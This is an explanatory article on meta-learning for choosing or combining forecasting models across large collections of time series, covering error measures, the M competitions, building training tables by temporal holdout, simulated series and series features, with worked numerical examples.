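# Meta-learning to choose or combine forecasting models across many time series

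## Why forecasters choose or combine models series by series

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as the daily sales of one product in one shop. Many organisations have to forecast thousands of series at once and can choose among different methods. Meta-learning trains a model, called the meta-learner, on how well the available methods forecast many past series. For each new series, the meta-learner then picks one method or sets the weights for an average of several.

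Walmart's sales data show how many series a forecaster may have to handle. In 2020 the American retailer supplied the data for a forecasting competition, described in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). Contestants received the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, which makes 30,490 series, one for each product in each store. Totals by department, store, state and other groupings bring the number to 42,840. Contestants had to forecast the next 28 days of every series.

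Suppose a retailer like this has four methods. The seasonal naive method repeats the sales from the same weekday last week. Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past sales in which recent days count most. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) regresses the series, or its changes, on its own recent values and recent forecast errors. The fourth, a neural network, trains on all the series together. Milk sells every day and peaks at the weekend, so the seasonal naive method does quite well on it. A model aeroplane sells on perhaps one day in ten, so repeating last week's sales is close to repeating noise. A product that arrived a month ago has too little history for a reliable ARIMA fit, but the network can learn from similar products.

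Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, use the no-free-lunch theorem to support the claim that no method is best everywhere. Under that theorem, no algorithm beats another on average over all possible problems. This is weak support, since sales histories are nowhere near a sample of all possible problems. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, give more direct evidence. They took the ten top entries in M4, a 2018 competition on 100,000 series, and counted how often each came first among the ten. The most frequent winner came first on 18.5% of the series. However, ten equally skilled methods would each come first on about a tenth of the series by luck alone, and nobody could tell beforehand on which. A meta-learner is useful only if the winner depends on something a forecaster can see before the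 outcomes arrive.

### Selection, combination and the forecast origin

The methods on offer are the candidate models, and the full set of them is the pool. Selection means using one candidate model for a series. Combination means averaging the forecasts of several:

combined forecast = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ

Here f₁ to fₘ are the forecasts of the m candidate models, and the weights w₁ to wₘ are zero or more and add up to one. Equal weights give the simple average. Selection is the special case of combination in which one model gets all the weight. The pool of candidates can be narrow. For example, the main benchmark in the Walmart competition uses only exponential smoothing models and picks the most accurate one for each product-store series.

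The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use, and the horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches. In the final round of the Walmart competition, the origin was day 1,941 and the horizon was 28 days, so contestants forecast days 1,942 to 1,969. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, point out that a method can be scored from a single origin at several horizons, or from several origins at a fixed horizon. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, held back between one and twelve of the last observations of yearly series and forecast one step ahead each time. They found that the ranking of the methods could switch from one origin to the next. So if ARIMA forecasts a series best from one origin, it may not do so from an origin a year later.

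### Three error measures

An error of 50 units is trivial in a forecast of milk sales but very large for a model aeroplane, so forecasters need an error measure that they can average across series. Three such measures are common in this literature. To illustrate them, suppose a product has weekly sales of 10, 12, 11, 14, 13 and 16. A candidate model forecasts 17 and 18 for the next two weeks, and actual sales are 18 and 20.

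The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, divides the average size of the forecast errors by the average error that a naive forecast made within the history:

MASE = (average of |actual − forecast| over the horizon) ÷ (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history)

In this formula yₜ is the observation at time t, and m is now the seasonal period. M4 set m at 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly, 24 for hourly and 1 for the rest. With m = 1, the week-to-week changes in the example are 2, 1, 3, 1 and 3, which average 2. The forecast errors are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so MASE is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

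Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE because the measures in use at the time, including percentage errors, become infinite or undefined on ordinary data. Their examples include Disney stock returns, which contain zeros and negative values, and sales of a lubricant in large containers, which contain zeros. MASE fails only when every past value equals the one a season earlier, because its denominator is then zero. A method can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast, because the denominator measures errors in forecasting one season ahead (one step when m is 1), while the forecasts being scored may reach much further. In the example, repeating the last value (16 and 16) gives errors of 2 and 4, so the naive forecast itself has a MASE of 1.5.

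The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each error by the midpoint of the actual and the forecast:

sMAPE = 100 × average over the horizon of |actual − forecast| ÷ ((|actual| + |forecast|) ÷ 2)

The example gives 1 ÷ 17.5 = 0.057 for the first week and 2 ÷ 19 = 0.105 for the second, so sMAPE is 8.12%. Castle and colleagues show that sMAPE is asymmetric despite its name and is lower for a forecast that is too high than for one that is too low by the same amount. If actual sales are 20, a forecast of 22 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 18 scores 10.5%. A meta-learner with sMAPE as its target will therefore slightly favour candidate models that forecast high.

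The overall weighted average, OWA, is the score that decided M4. It compares both measures with those of a benchmark called Naive2:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE ÷ sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE ÷ MASE of Naive2)

Naive2 tests each series for seasonality and forecasts by repeating the last value. If the series is seasonal, it divides out the seasonal pattern first and multiplies it back in afterwards. The example has no seasonal pattern, so Naive2 forecasts 16 and 16, with a MASE of 1.5 and an sMAPE of 16.99%. The candidate's errors relative to Naive2's are 0.75 ÷ 1.5 = 0.50 and 8.12 ÷ 16.99 = 0.478, which average to an OWA of 0.489. An OWA of 1 would mean the candidate was no better than Naive2.

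With more than one series, the result depends on whether errors are averaged before or after dividing by the benchmark's. The M4 organisers, whom Egrioglu and Fildes quote, averaged sMAPE and MASE over all the series first, then divided by the benchmark's averages. If a second series is added on which the candidate has a MASE of 5.25 and Naive2 has one of 4.5, both average 3 and the ratio is 1. Averaging the two series' ratios, 0.50 and 1.17, would instead give 0.83 and make the candidate look clearly better than the benchmark. Series that are hard to forecast therefore dominate OWA. Egrioglu and Fildes note that the errors are heavily skewed across series, and would use medians instead of means.

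When a product sells nothing on most days, a flat forecast of zero often scores best on any measure that uses absolute errors, but it doesn't help a retailer decide how much to stock. For such series, Li and colleagues describe the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), a squared-error relative of MASE that rewards forecasts of the mean.

### Why averaging helps

Squared errors make the case for combination easy to state exactly. Let y be the actual value, fᵢ the forecast of candidate model i, wᵢ its weight, and c the combined forecast. Each candidate's error splits in two: fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − c) + (c − y). Square this and take the weighted average over the candidates. The cross term contains the weighted average of fᵢ − c, which is zero because c is the weighted average of the fᵢ. Rearranging what is left gives

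(c − y)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the combination equals the average squared error of its members minus a term for how far they spread around the combination. Li and colleagues give the same identity averaged over the horizon, with the spread written in pairs:

MSE of the combination = Σ wᵢ MSEᵢ − Σ wᵢwⱼ Divᵢⱼ

MSE is the mean squared error, the second sum runs over all pairs of candidates, and Divᵢⱼ is the mean squared difference between the forecasts of i and j.

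We can check the identity with the same example, in which actual sales were 18 and 20 and the first candidate predicted 17 and 18. Suppose a second candidate predicted 21 and 21. The candidates' mean squared errors are 2.5 and 5, which average 3.75. Their forecasts differ by 4 and 3, so Div is (16 + 9) ÷ 2 = 12.5, and with equal weights the pair term is ½ × ½ × 12.5 = 3.125. By the identity, the combination's mean squared error should be 3.75 − 3.125 = 0.625. Computed directly, the average forecasts are 19 and 19.5, the errors are 1 and 0.5, and their mean square is 0.625. The combination has a lower mean squared error than either candidate, even though the second candidate's is twice the first's.

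The identity compares the combination with the average member, not with the best one, so it guarantees less than this favorable example may suggest. If the first candidate is instead paired with the naive forecast of 16 and 16, whose mean squared error is 10, the average member scores 6.25 and the pair term is only 0.625. The combination then scores 5.625, more than twice the 2.5 of the first candidate alone. Both forecasts were too low, so averaging them cancelled little of the error. A forecaster who knew in advance that the naive forecast would do so badly should have left it out. The choice between selection and combination depends largely on how much forecasters can know in advance about each model's performance.

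The guarantee is weaker for absolute errors, and hence for MASE. The combination's error is never higher than the weighted average of its members' errors, but it is lower only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. With sMAPE, the combination can do worse than that average. If actual sales are 1 and two candidates forecast 1 and 9, their sMAPEs are 0% and 160%, which average 80%, while their equal-weight combination of 5 scores 133%.

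Diversity is therefore useful in a pool. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, likewise say that combined forecasts are more valuable when the methods differ enough that their errors are not highly correlated. The spread term contains no actual values, so a forecaster can compute it at the forecast origin, and some meta-learners use it as an input. The weights are harder to set because the forecaster has to estimate them from past errors, and Li and colleagues note that simple averages often beat more sophisticated weights for that reason.

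### Rice's algorithm selection problem

The problem of picking a method case by case also arises outside forecasting. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice stated it in general form as the algorithm selection problem. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (2009) describes it as the question of which algorithm is likely to perform best on a given problem. Each of the four parts of Rice's framework has a counterpart in forecasting.

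| Rice's framework | In forecasting |
|---|---|
| Problem space: every problem one may have to solve | Every series the organisation may have to forecast, each at a given origin and horizon |
| Feature space: measurable properties of a problem | Numbers computed from the series up to the origin, such as the strength of its trend or weekly cycle |
| Algorithm space: the algorithms available | The pool of candidate models |
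| Performance measure: how well an algorithm did on a problem | The forecast error over the horizon, for instance MASE |

The task is to find a mapping from a series' features to forecasting models that gives accurate forecasts across the full range of series. This mapping, called the meta-learner, returns one model for selection or a set of weights for combination. Because it uses only the features, two series with identical features get the same model or weights, even if different models would suit them best.

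Forecasting fits the framework imperfectly because a model's performance is hard to measure. A sorting program that is fast on a given list today will be fast on it tomorrow, so one run is enough to measure its speed. A forecaster who scores ARIMA on 28 days of sales gets one noisy measurement of its accuracy, and another model may score better over the next 28 days. A meta-learner's training data therefore include many series on which the best-scoring model won by chance.

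Machine-learning researchers began treating Rice's question as a learning task in the early 1990s, around the time forecasters were writing selection and weighting rules by hand. They called the field meta-learning. Li and colleagues credit Ricardo Prudêncio and Teresa Ludermir with introducing the term to forecast model selection in 2004.

In neural network research, meta-learning usually means training a network so that it adapts quickly to new tasks. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting*, describe this as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts a predictor to one task, here one series, and the outer loop adjusts the adaptation procedure so that it works well over many tasks. Fitting an ARIMA model to a series is an inner loop alone, with a procedure that a human analyst settled beforehand. Training with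 both loops produces a single forecaster that can handle series from a collection it has never seen. A meta-learner in Rice's sense instead chooses among forecasters or weights them, and produces no forecasts of its own. Both kinds learn across many series in order to do better on the next one, and Oreshkin and colleagues count learned combination weights as a form of meta-learning too. A network trained in their way can also be one of the candidate models in the pool.

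### The test collections

Most of the evidence on meta-learners comes from five public collections of series. Four are from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. The fifth, GIFT-Eval, is a benchmark for pretrained forecasters, which are large networks that forecast new series without further fitting.

| Collection | Year | Series | Contents |
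|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 | Demography, industry and economics |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 other series |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | 23,000 yearly, 24,000 quarterly, 48,000 monthly, 359 weekly, 4,227 daily and 414 hourly series |
| M5 | 2020 | 42,840 | Daily unit sales at Walmart, from single products up to totals |
| GIFT-Eval | 2024 | 144,246 | 23 datasets from seven domains at ten frequencies |

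The M1 series are short, with between 9 and 132 observations according to the documentation of *Mcomp*, a software package that distributes them. M4 series range from 13 to almost 10,000 observations, and the forecast horizon depends on the frequency: 6 steps for yearly series, 8 for quarterly, 18 for monthly, 13 for weekly, 14 for daily and 48 for hourly. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of M4 and so largely determine any overall score. The organisers removed the names and dates of the M4 series. Castle and colleagues point out that some series may then extend later in time than others, which complicates learning across them. M5 instead contains correlated series from one company, with many days of zero sales, and includes data on prices and promotions.

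GIFT-Eval is less independent of M4 than its size suggests. The dataset list in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) includes M4's 24,000 quarterly and 48,000 monthly series. In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) count 99,974 economic and financial series in the benchmark, exactly the size of M4 less 26 yearly series. M4 therefore makes up about 69% of GIFT-Eval's series and counts for most of any average taken over them. However, the benchmark reports its results over 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, and M4 supplies only six of these, one for each frequency, so it counts for very little in an average over combinations.

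## Turning a collection of series into training examples

A meta-learner needs examples of which candidate models did well on which series, and most organisations have never kept such a record. Forecasters can reconstruct it with temporal holdout. They go back to an earlier forecast origin, forecast from there with every model in the pool, and score the forecasts against what happened next. Each series gives one row of the meta-learner's training table, with its features as inputs and the models' errors as the outcome to predict.

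### One series, one row

Suppose a product has ten years of annual sales, in thousands of units:

20, 25, 24, 28, 26, 29, 32, 33, 31, 35

The forecaster wants forecasts three years ahead, so the last three of the ten yearly values are held out as the outcome. Three candidate models forecast years 8 to 10 from the first seven values alone. The naive method repeats 32, the value for year 7. The drift method extends the straight line from the year 1 value to the year 7 value, which rises by 2 a year. The moving average repeats 29, the mean of years 5 to 7. MASE divides each model's mean absolute error by 3, the average absolute year-to-year change over the first seven years.

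| Candidate model | Forecasts | Absolute errors | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 32, 32, 32 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.56 |
| Drift | 34, 36, 38 | 1, 5, 3 | 1.00 |
| Moving average | 29, 29, 29 | 4, 2, 6 | 1.33 |

Two features will do for the example. One is the length of the history, 7. The other is a crude measure of trend, the net change over the history divided by the sum of the absolute yearly changes, here 12 ÷ 18 = 0.67. The finished row is then:

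| Length | Trend | Naive | Drift | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The features have to come from the truncated series only. Over all ten years the trend feature is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60, lower than before because sales dipped in year 9. The same dip spoiled the drift forecast, so a meta-learner given the ten-year figure would learn when the drift method fails from a number that already reflects part of the failure. It would look accurate on the training table but do worse on real forecasts, where any dip is still to come. The models' parameters, seasonal patterns and the denominator of MASE also have to come from the truncated series only. When the forecaster later needs years 11 to 13, 0.60 and a length of 10 become the correct inputs, because the outcomes now lie beyond year 10.

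Because of the holdout, the table shows how the models perform with less history than they will have in use. A yearly M4 series of 13 observations, for example, loses 6 of them. Models that need long histories may look worse in the table than they would be at the real forecast origin.

### The rules in a working package

*Forecasting Metalearning Example* (Montero-Manso, 2018) demonstrates the procedure with M4metalearning, the R package behind the second-place entry in M4. The package truncates the series before it computes forecasts, errors and features. Its nine candidate models, which Montero-Manso (2018) describes in *Methodology*, range from the naive method to ARIMA and a small neural network.

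The package tries to keep at least 7 observations of history, or two seasonal cycles plus one observation if that is longer. The minimum is therefore 7 for yearly data, 9 for quarterly and 25 for monthly. With M4's 18-month horizon, a monthly series needs 43 observations for a full holdout. If it has only 30, the package keeps 25 and scores the models on the other 5. Nothing in the table distinguishes the resulting row from the others, although it measures accuracy only at short horizons.

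If a series is shorter than 27 months, the package cannot hold out even two real observations. It prints a warning and adds copies of the series' mean to the end until it can hold out two values. For a series of 25 months or fewer, both of the "actual" values are then this mean, so the model that forecasts closest to the mean scores best in that row. A retailer with many new products would do better to leave such series out.

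When a model fails to fit, for example on a constant series, the package substitutes the seasonal naive forecast and records that forecast's error in the table under the failed model's name. This is harmless as long as the package makes the same substitution when it produces the real forecasts, as it does here.

The recorded error is a variant of OWA with the seasonal naive method as the benchmark instead of Naive2. Montero-Manso prints three rows from real M4 series, of which these are some of the columns:

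| Length after the cut | Seasonal period | Trend strength | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | Neural network | Theta | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 | **0.12** | 0.31 |
| 23 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | **0.89** | 1.97 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| 51 | 12 | 0.84 | 1.59 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 1.59 | **1.23** |

Theta is closely related to exponential smoothing with a drift. A different model wins in each row, but in the first two rows the winner leads the next model by only 0.02 and 0.04. If the table stored only the winner's name, these near-ties would look the same as clear wins.

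### The reference set and the target population

The series in the training table make up the reference set. In the M4 entry, these were the same 100,000 series that the meta-learner had to forecast, cut off one forecast horizon earlier. According to its documentation, the successor package, *FFORMA*, also allows the same dataset to be used for training and forecasting. When the same series are used for both, the meta-learner has to generalise to a later period but not to unfamiliar series.

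Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018), in *Meta-learning how to forecast time series*, consider the harder case in which the new series are not in the reference set. They treat the reference set as a sample from a target population that the new series will also come from. This assumes that the new series have features in the range the reference set covers, and that the same models forecast best for a given set of features in both. Forecasters can check the range before forecasting, but they can check whether the same models forecast best only when the outcomes arrive.

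Talagala, Li and Kang (2019) show one way to check whether a reference set covers the target series. Their method, FFORMPP, predicts each model's error from a series' features. The real series in its reference set came from M1 and M3, and the targets were the far more numerous M4 series. To compare the two sets, they reduced the reference set's features to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and plotted the M4 series on the same plane. Most fell inside the region that the reference set covered. However, the two dimensions hold only about half of the variation in the features, so a series can fall inside that region and still be unusual in some other respect.

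A forecaster can also train a meta-learner on a large collection and apply it to smaller ones. Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026), in *MetaARIMA*, build their training examples from M4 and forecast M1, M3 and a tourism collection without retraining. Their candidate models are different ARIMA specifications, and they train separate meta-learners for yearly, quarterly and monthly data.

### Simulated series

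If the reference set is small, or has too few series of some kind, a forecaster can add artificial ones. Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos fit ARIMA and exponential smoothing models to the observed series with automatic procedures, then simulate new series from the fitted models. If the fitted model for the ten-year product were "last year plus 2, plus random noise", each new draw of the noise would give another plausible sales history with the same drift. Because ARIMA and exponential smoothing are also among the usual candidate models, they are likely to look better on simulated rows than they would on real sales.

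Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019), in *GRATIS*, use a broader generator, the mixture autoregressive model. It has K components, each an autoregression with its own coefficients and noise level. At every time step one component produces the next value, and component k does so with probability αₖ:

xₜ = φₖ₀ + φₖ₁xₜ₋₁ + … + φₖₚxₜ₋ₚ + σₖεₜ

Here εₜ is standard normal noise. A component with a probability of 0.01 and a very different mean produces rare extreme values, and components with different noise levels produce calm and volatile stretches. For each new series, Kang and colleagues draw the number of components (one to five), the probabilities and the coefficients at random. Each component has a 0.9 probability of being differenced, meaning that it models changes instead of levels. The series lengths come from M4. Generating 1,000 monthly series of 200 observations took 26 seconds on a laptop.

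To compare simulated and real series, Kang and colleagues mapped their features onto a plane and divided it into 900 cells. Cells with M4 series but no simulated ones made up 1.7% of the grid for yearly data, 1.3% for quarterly and 3.0% for monthly. Cells with M4 series but no M3 series made up 55%, 54% and 45%, although M3 has only 645 yearly series, too few to fill 900 cells. The simulated series' coverage supports only the claim that they span the range of features found in real series, because one simulated series is enough to cover a cell, whichever model forecasts best there.

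Kang and colleagues trained a meta-learner only on simulated series, 10,000 for each frequency, and applied it to M3. Its median MASE was 0.831 when it selected one model and 0.807 when it weighted all nine candidates. The best single candidate, ARIMA, scored 0.855, and the simple average scored 0.872. When the kind of mixture model used to generate the training series was itself fitted to the yearly M3 series, its forecasts had a median MASE of 2.311, worse than the naive method's 2.267. A generator can evidently produce useful training series without modelling any particular real series well.

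FFORMPP compares training with and without simulated series. With linear regression as the meta-learner, adding 10,000 simulated series per frequency to the M1 and M3 series lowered the average MASE on M4 from 1.60 to 1.18 for quarterly data and from 1.12 to 1.05 for monthly data. The yearly MASE stayed at 3.38. With a more flexible Bayesian regression, the monthly MASE fell from 1.47 to 0.89. The 0.89 is for a combination of four models, so if the run without simulated series selected single models, some of that gain comes from combining.

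M1 and M3 have no weekly, daily or hourly series like those in M4, so for those frequencies FFORMPP was trained only on simulated series. On hourly data its combination had a MASE of 0.96, better than any single candidate. On daily data its MASE was 3.62, worse than the 3.27 from repeating the last value. Talagala and colleagues warn that training only on simulated series is dangerous if those series do not represent the target population, and they advise it only when no real data are available.

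Simulation can add series to sparse regions of the feature space. Kang and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best parameter settings so far, until the simulated series have the features the user wants. FFORMPP's monthly reference series were far more seasonal than M4's, and its designers suggest correcting this by generating series with weak seasonality. Li and colleagues describe a faster alternative that splits real series into trend and seasonal parts and rescales each, though it yields only series in which the two parts are added together.

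None of these methods adds information about how real series behave after the forecast origin. If sales of Walmart's products tend to slump after a promotion, a generator that doesn't model promotions will produce rows without that slump. The relation between features and winning models in simulated rows comes from the generator, and real rows are needed to correct it.

### One origin or several

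Most of these tables use a single forecast origin per series. In the ten-year example, the naive method had the lowest error for a three-year forecast from year 7. For forecasts one year ahead, the best method depends on the origin. The naive and drift methods tie from year 7, with an error of 1 each. The moving average is best from year 8, with an error of 0.3, and the drift method is best from year 9, with an error of 2.6. A table with a single origin would use only one of these results to represent the series.

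According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), testing models from several forecast origins is fairer than testing them from one because the origins cover seasonal shifts and changes in level or trend. The forecaster can average each model's errors over the origins, which gives a steadier target and leaves the number of rows unchanged. Alternatively, the forecaster can make each origin a separate row, with features recomputed at that date, so that the meta-learner can learn that different models suit the same product at different times.

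Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, use one row per forecast origin. Their meta-learner predicts when a forecast is likely to go badly wrong, which requires the same kind of table. They obtain 26,126 rows from 1,428 monthly M3 series, about 18 per series, with features from the 12 months before each origin. They take origins only from the second half of each series so that the forecasting model always has enough history. Rows from the same series are closely related, so a validation split has to keep them together.

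Taking 18 origins from one series adds less information than taking one origin from each of 18 products, because the extra rows do not widen the range of series in the reference set. Each extra origin also usually requires refitting the pool of models. FFORMPP uses one fixed origin for a different reason, to keep its results comparable with published M4 results.

### Where the computing cost falls

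Building the training table requires fitting every candidate model to every series at every origin. For the M4 entry, that meant 100,000 × 9 = 900,000 fits, and its ARIMA method searched exhaustively for the best specification on each series. Montero-Manso (2018), in *Reproducibility*, warns that this takes hours. The successor package can spread the work over several processors and save its progress, so that a power cut loses only one batch of series.

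All this work can happen long before a forecast is due, which Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos count as a key advantage of their approach. At forecasting time, selection requires computing each series' features and fitting one model to it. A combination that gives every model some weight requires refitting every model in the pool on each series' full history. With nine models, Walmart's 30,490 product-store series would need 274,410 fits each time the company forecasts.

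As a compromise, FFORMPP ranks the models and fits only the top four. Talagala and colleagues report that this takes 190 seconds for 100 monthly series, compared with 666 seconds for running all ten monthly candidates separately. This probably overstates the saving. FFORMPP chose ARIMA for 89% of monthly series, and ARIMA alone took 448 seconds per 100 series. Multiplying each model's time by how often FFORMPP chose it gives roughly 540 seconds, so the reported 190 can hardly include all the fitting, timed the same way. By this estimate, dropping six of the ten models saves only about a fifth of the time, because the slowest models are also among the most accurate and so are usually selected.

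MetaARIMA does more of the computation in advance. A seasonal series can have 400 candidate ARIMA specifications, and the method scores all of them on the reference series. For a new series, it computes the features, shortlists promising and dissimilar specifications, and tests them on a small part of the data. It discards the worse half and repeats the test on more data until one is left. These tests require a few extra fits at forecasting time, but they base the final choice partly on evidence from the new series itself.

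## Features that describe a series

A meta-learner uses only the features of a series, so a useful feature must differ between series that different candidate models forecast best. For a retailer, the strength of the weekly cycle does this by separating products like milk from products like model aeroplanes. If every model in the pool handled weekly cycles equally well, this feature would still describe the series accurately but would not help choose a model.

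The mean has little value for this purpose, according to Li and colleagues. A retailer who starts to count sales in dozens divides the mean, the forecasts and their errors by twelve, so MASE and the best model stay the same. A feature that changes when the best choice doesn't can only mislead. A feature is also useless if it has the same value for every series, as did three of the 24 features that Barak, Nasiri and Rostamzadeh (2019) computed for 111 series of daily withdrawals from British cash machines in *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach*.

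Talagala and colleagues name inadequate features as one of three likely reasons for a failed selection, along with an unsuitable learner and training series with too little variety.

### The 42 features used in M4

The second-place entry in M4 took most of its 42 features from *tsfeatures*, an R package. The table gives the main ones, with their values for a textbook series of 144 monthly airline passenger totals.

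| Feature | What it measures | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Trend strength | How much of the variation, apart from the seasonal pattern, comes from the trend | 0.991 |
| Seasonal strength | How much of the variation, apart from the trend, comes from the seasonal pattern | 0.941 |
| Spectral entropy | How evenly the variation spreads over cycles of all lengths; it is highest for pure noise | 0.296 |
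| First autocorrelation | Correlation between each value and the one before | 0.948 |
| First autocorrelation of the changes | The same for month-to-month changes | 0.303 |
| KPSS statistic | High values are evidence that the series does not keep returning to a fixed level | 2.739 |
| Phillips–Perron statistic | Strongly negative values are evidence that it does | −6.566 |
| Smoothing parameters | How fast a fitted exponential smoothing model revises its level and its slope (0 to 1) | 0.9999 and 0.0001 |
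| Length | Number of observations | 144 |

Several of these features directly suggest a candidate model. The KPSS and Phillips–Perron statistics come from tests for a unit root, the property that a shock to the series never fades. The last value is a good starting point for forecasting a series with a unit root, while an average of past values is better if shocks fade. The smoothing parameters of the airline series describe a model that sets its level to each new observation and almost never revises its slope, so it forecasts much like the drift method.

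Trend strength comes from splitting the series into a smooth trend f, a seasonal pattern s and a remainder e:

trend strength = max(0, 1 − Var(e) ÷ Var(f + e))

Seasonal strength has the same formula with s in place of f. The product from the last section had sales of 20, 25, 24, 28, 26, 29 and 32 in its first seven years. The package fits a flexible curve to yearly data, but a straight line keeps the arithmetic simple. The best-fitting line rises by 1.64 a year. The variance around it is 2.31 and the variance of the sales is 14.90, so the trend strength is 1 − 2.31 ÷ 14.90 = 0.845. The floor at zero is necessary because the trend and the remainder can move in opposite directions, so that their sum varies less than the remainder alone. Without the floor, the formula would then give a negative number.

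Some features, unlike ratios of variances, depend on the units of the series. Linearity, the size of the straight-line part of the trend, is 1,325 for the raw airline series and 11.0 after the package's default standardisation. Anyone who calls the feature functions one by one has to standardise each series separately.

Other features in the set include curvature, the number of times the series crosses its median, the longest run of values within a narrow band, and measures of how much the mean and variance differ between stretches of the series. For products that sell only occasionally, Li and colleagues describe a separate set of nine features covering how intermittent, volatile and regular the demand is and whether the product is becoming obsolete.

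The best model can also depend on the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast is. M4 had one horizon for each frequency, so the seasonal period (one of the 42 features) largely indicated the horizon. A retailer who needs forecasts for both next week and next month has to add the horizon as an input. *Two-Step Meta-Learning for Time-Series Forecasting Ensemble* (2020) uses a random forest as the meta-learner, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each split in a tree considers a random subset of the features, plus the horizon and the type of data (daily, weekly or monthly), which are always included.

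### Short histories and changed patterns

When a series has few observations, a feature can take a high value by chance. If the series is pure noise, a straight line fitted to n observations still gives an average trend strength of 1 ÷ (n − 1). That is 0.01 for 101 observations but 0.17 for seven, and a flexible curve gives a higher average. Dropping the last year from the example lowers its trend strength from 0.845 to 0.75.

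Some features stop measuring anything when a series is short. One of the 42, meant to detect whether volatile periods cluster together, is the R² from regressing each squared value on the 12 before it. A series of 23 years leaves 11 rows for a regression with 13 coefficients, which fits perfectly whatever the data are. Montero-Manso's printed example has a yearly series of this length, and its value for this feature is 1.00. Every series of 14 to 25 observations will get the same value, so the feature cannot distinguish between them.

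Longer series have the opposite problem, because much of their history may no longer apply. Suppose a shop sold 10 units a year for four years, then 20 a year for the next four after a competitor closed. Its sales have a trend strength of 0.76 when measured with a straight-line trend, not far below that of the steadily growing product. A meta-learner that has learned that drift does well on strongly trending series will favour drift here, although sales have been flat for the last four years. The *tsfeatures* package can find the largest jump in level between two neighbouring windows, but this feature is not among the 42. Barak (2021) points out in *Meta-learning for Forecasting Model Selection* that features of a whole series also average away local events such as promotions.

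Features computed on a recent window reflect changes in a series sooner, but they are estimated from less data. Inácio and colleagues use 12-month windows, and a single year of monthly data is not enough to tell whether a December peak is seasonal or a one-off.

### Feature libraries and learned features

A forecaster can compute a large number of features and use the data to select among them, instead of choosing features by hand. Li and colleagues list the main libraries. *hctsa* has over 7,000 features, and *catch22* is a subset of 22 selected from it. The Python library *tsfresh* computes basic statistics, correlations, entropies, the coefficients of standard models and many other features.

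Many of these features nearly duplicate one another, so a selection step usually follows. Li and colleagues describe a three-stage procedure that Theodorou and colleagues applied to the Walmart data in 2022. Theodorou and colleagues first discarded features that hardly varied across series or did not separate groups of series. Next they compared each series with its nearest neighbours and gave higher scores to features that differed between neighbours with different outcomes. Finally they grouped features with correlations above 0.8 and kept the highest-scoring one in each group. This left 42 features, the same number as in the M4 entry but a different set, and some of them are hard to interpret. However, the aim was to describe the Walmart data, and the features that do this best need not be the ones that best predict which model will forecast most accurately.

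A meta-learner can also learn its features from the series. One such method, by Li, Kang and Li (2020), turns each series into a picture called a recurrence plot. Both axes are time, and the point for times i and j shows how close the series' values at those two times are. A weekly cycle produces diagonal stripes seven days apart, a trend makes the picture fade with distance from the main diagonal, and noise gives an even speckle. The method then extracts features from the picture in one of two ways. The first finds distinctive small patches, sorts them into types and records which types occur in which part of the picture. The second uses a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and retrains only its last layer. The features then go into the same kind of weighting model as in the M4 entry.

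This method needs no expert to pick features, and it retains local detail that a single trend figure loses. However, the features are hard to interpret when the meta-learner makes a strange choice. Because the plot depends on distances, a series and its upside-down copy give the same picture. This does little harm if the candidate models treat growth and decline alike, but a retailer whose pool contains a model that never forecasts below zero would lose useful information.

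Barak tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the series. On series simulated from two kinds of exponential smoothing, eight of these numbers separated the two kinds with a straight boundary, while 426 *tsfresh* features did not separate them easily. Recognising how a series was generated is simpler than predicting which model will forecast it best. Barak also trained a network to choose a model directly from the raw series. It did well on series with a level or a trend, but less clearly so on seasonal ones. In *FRANS* (2022), features learned without labels beat both handcrafted features and standard feature selection when fed to the meta-learner from the M4 entry.

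### Disagreement between the forecasts

The candidates' own forecasts are another source of inputs. Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, use how far each pair of them lies apart, the same quantity that makes combinations beat their average member under squared error. For candidates i and j, the feature is

(sum over the horizon of (fᵢ − fⱼ)²) ÷ (the same sum added up over all pairs)

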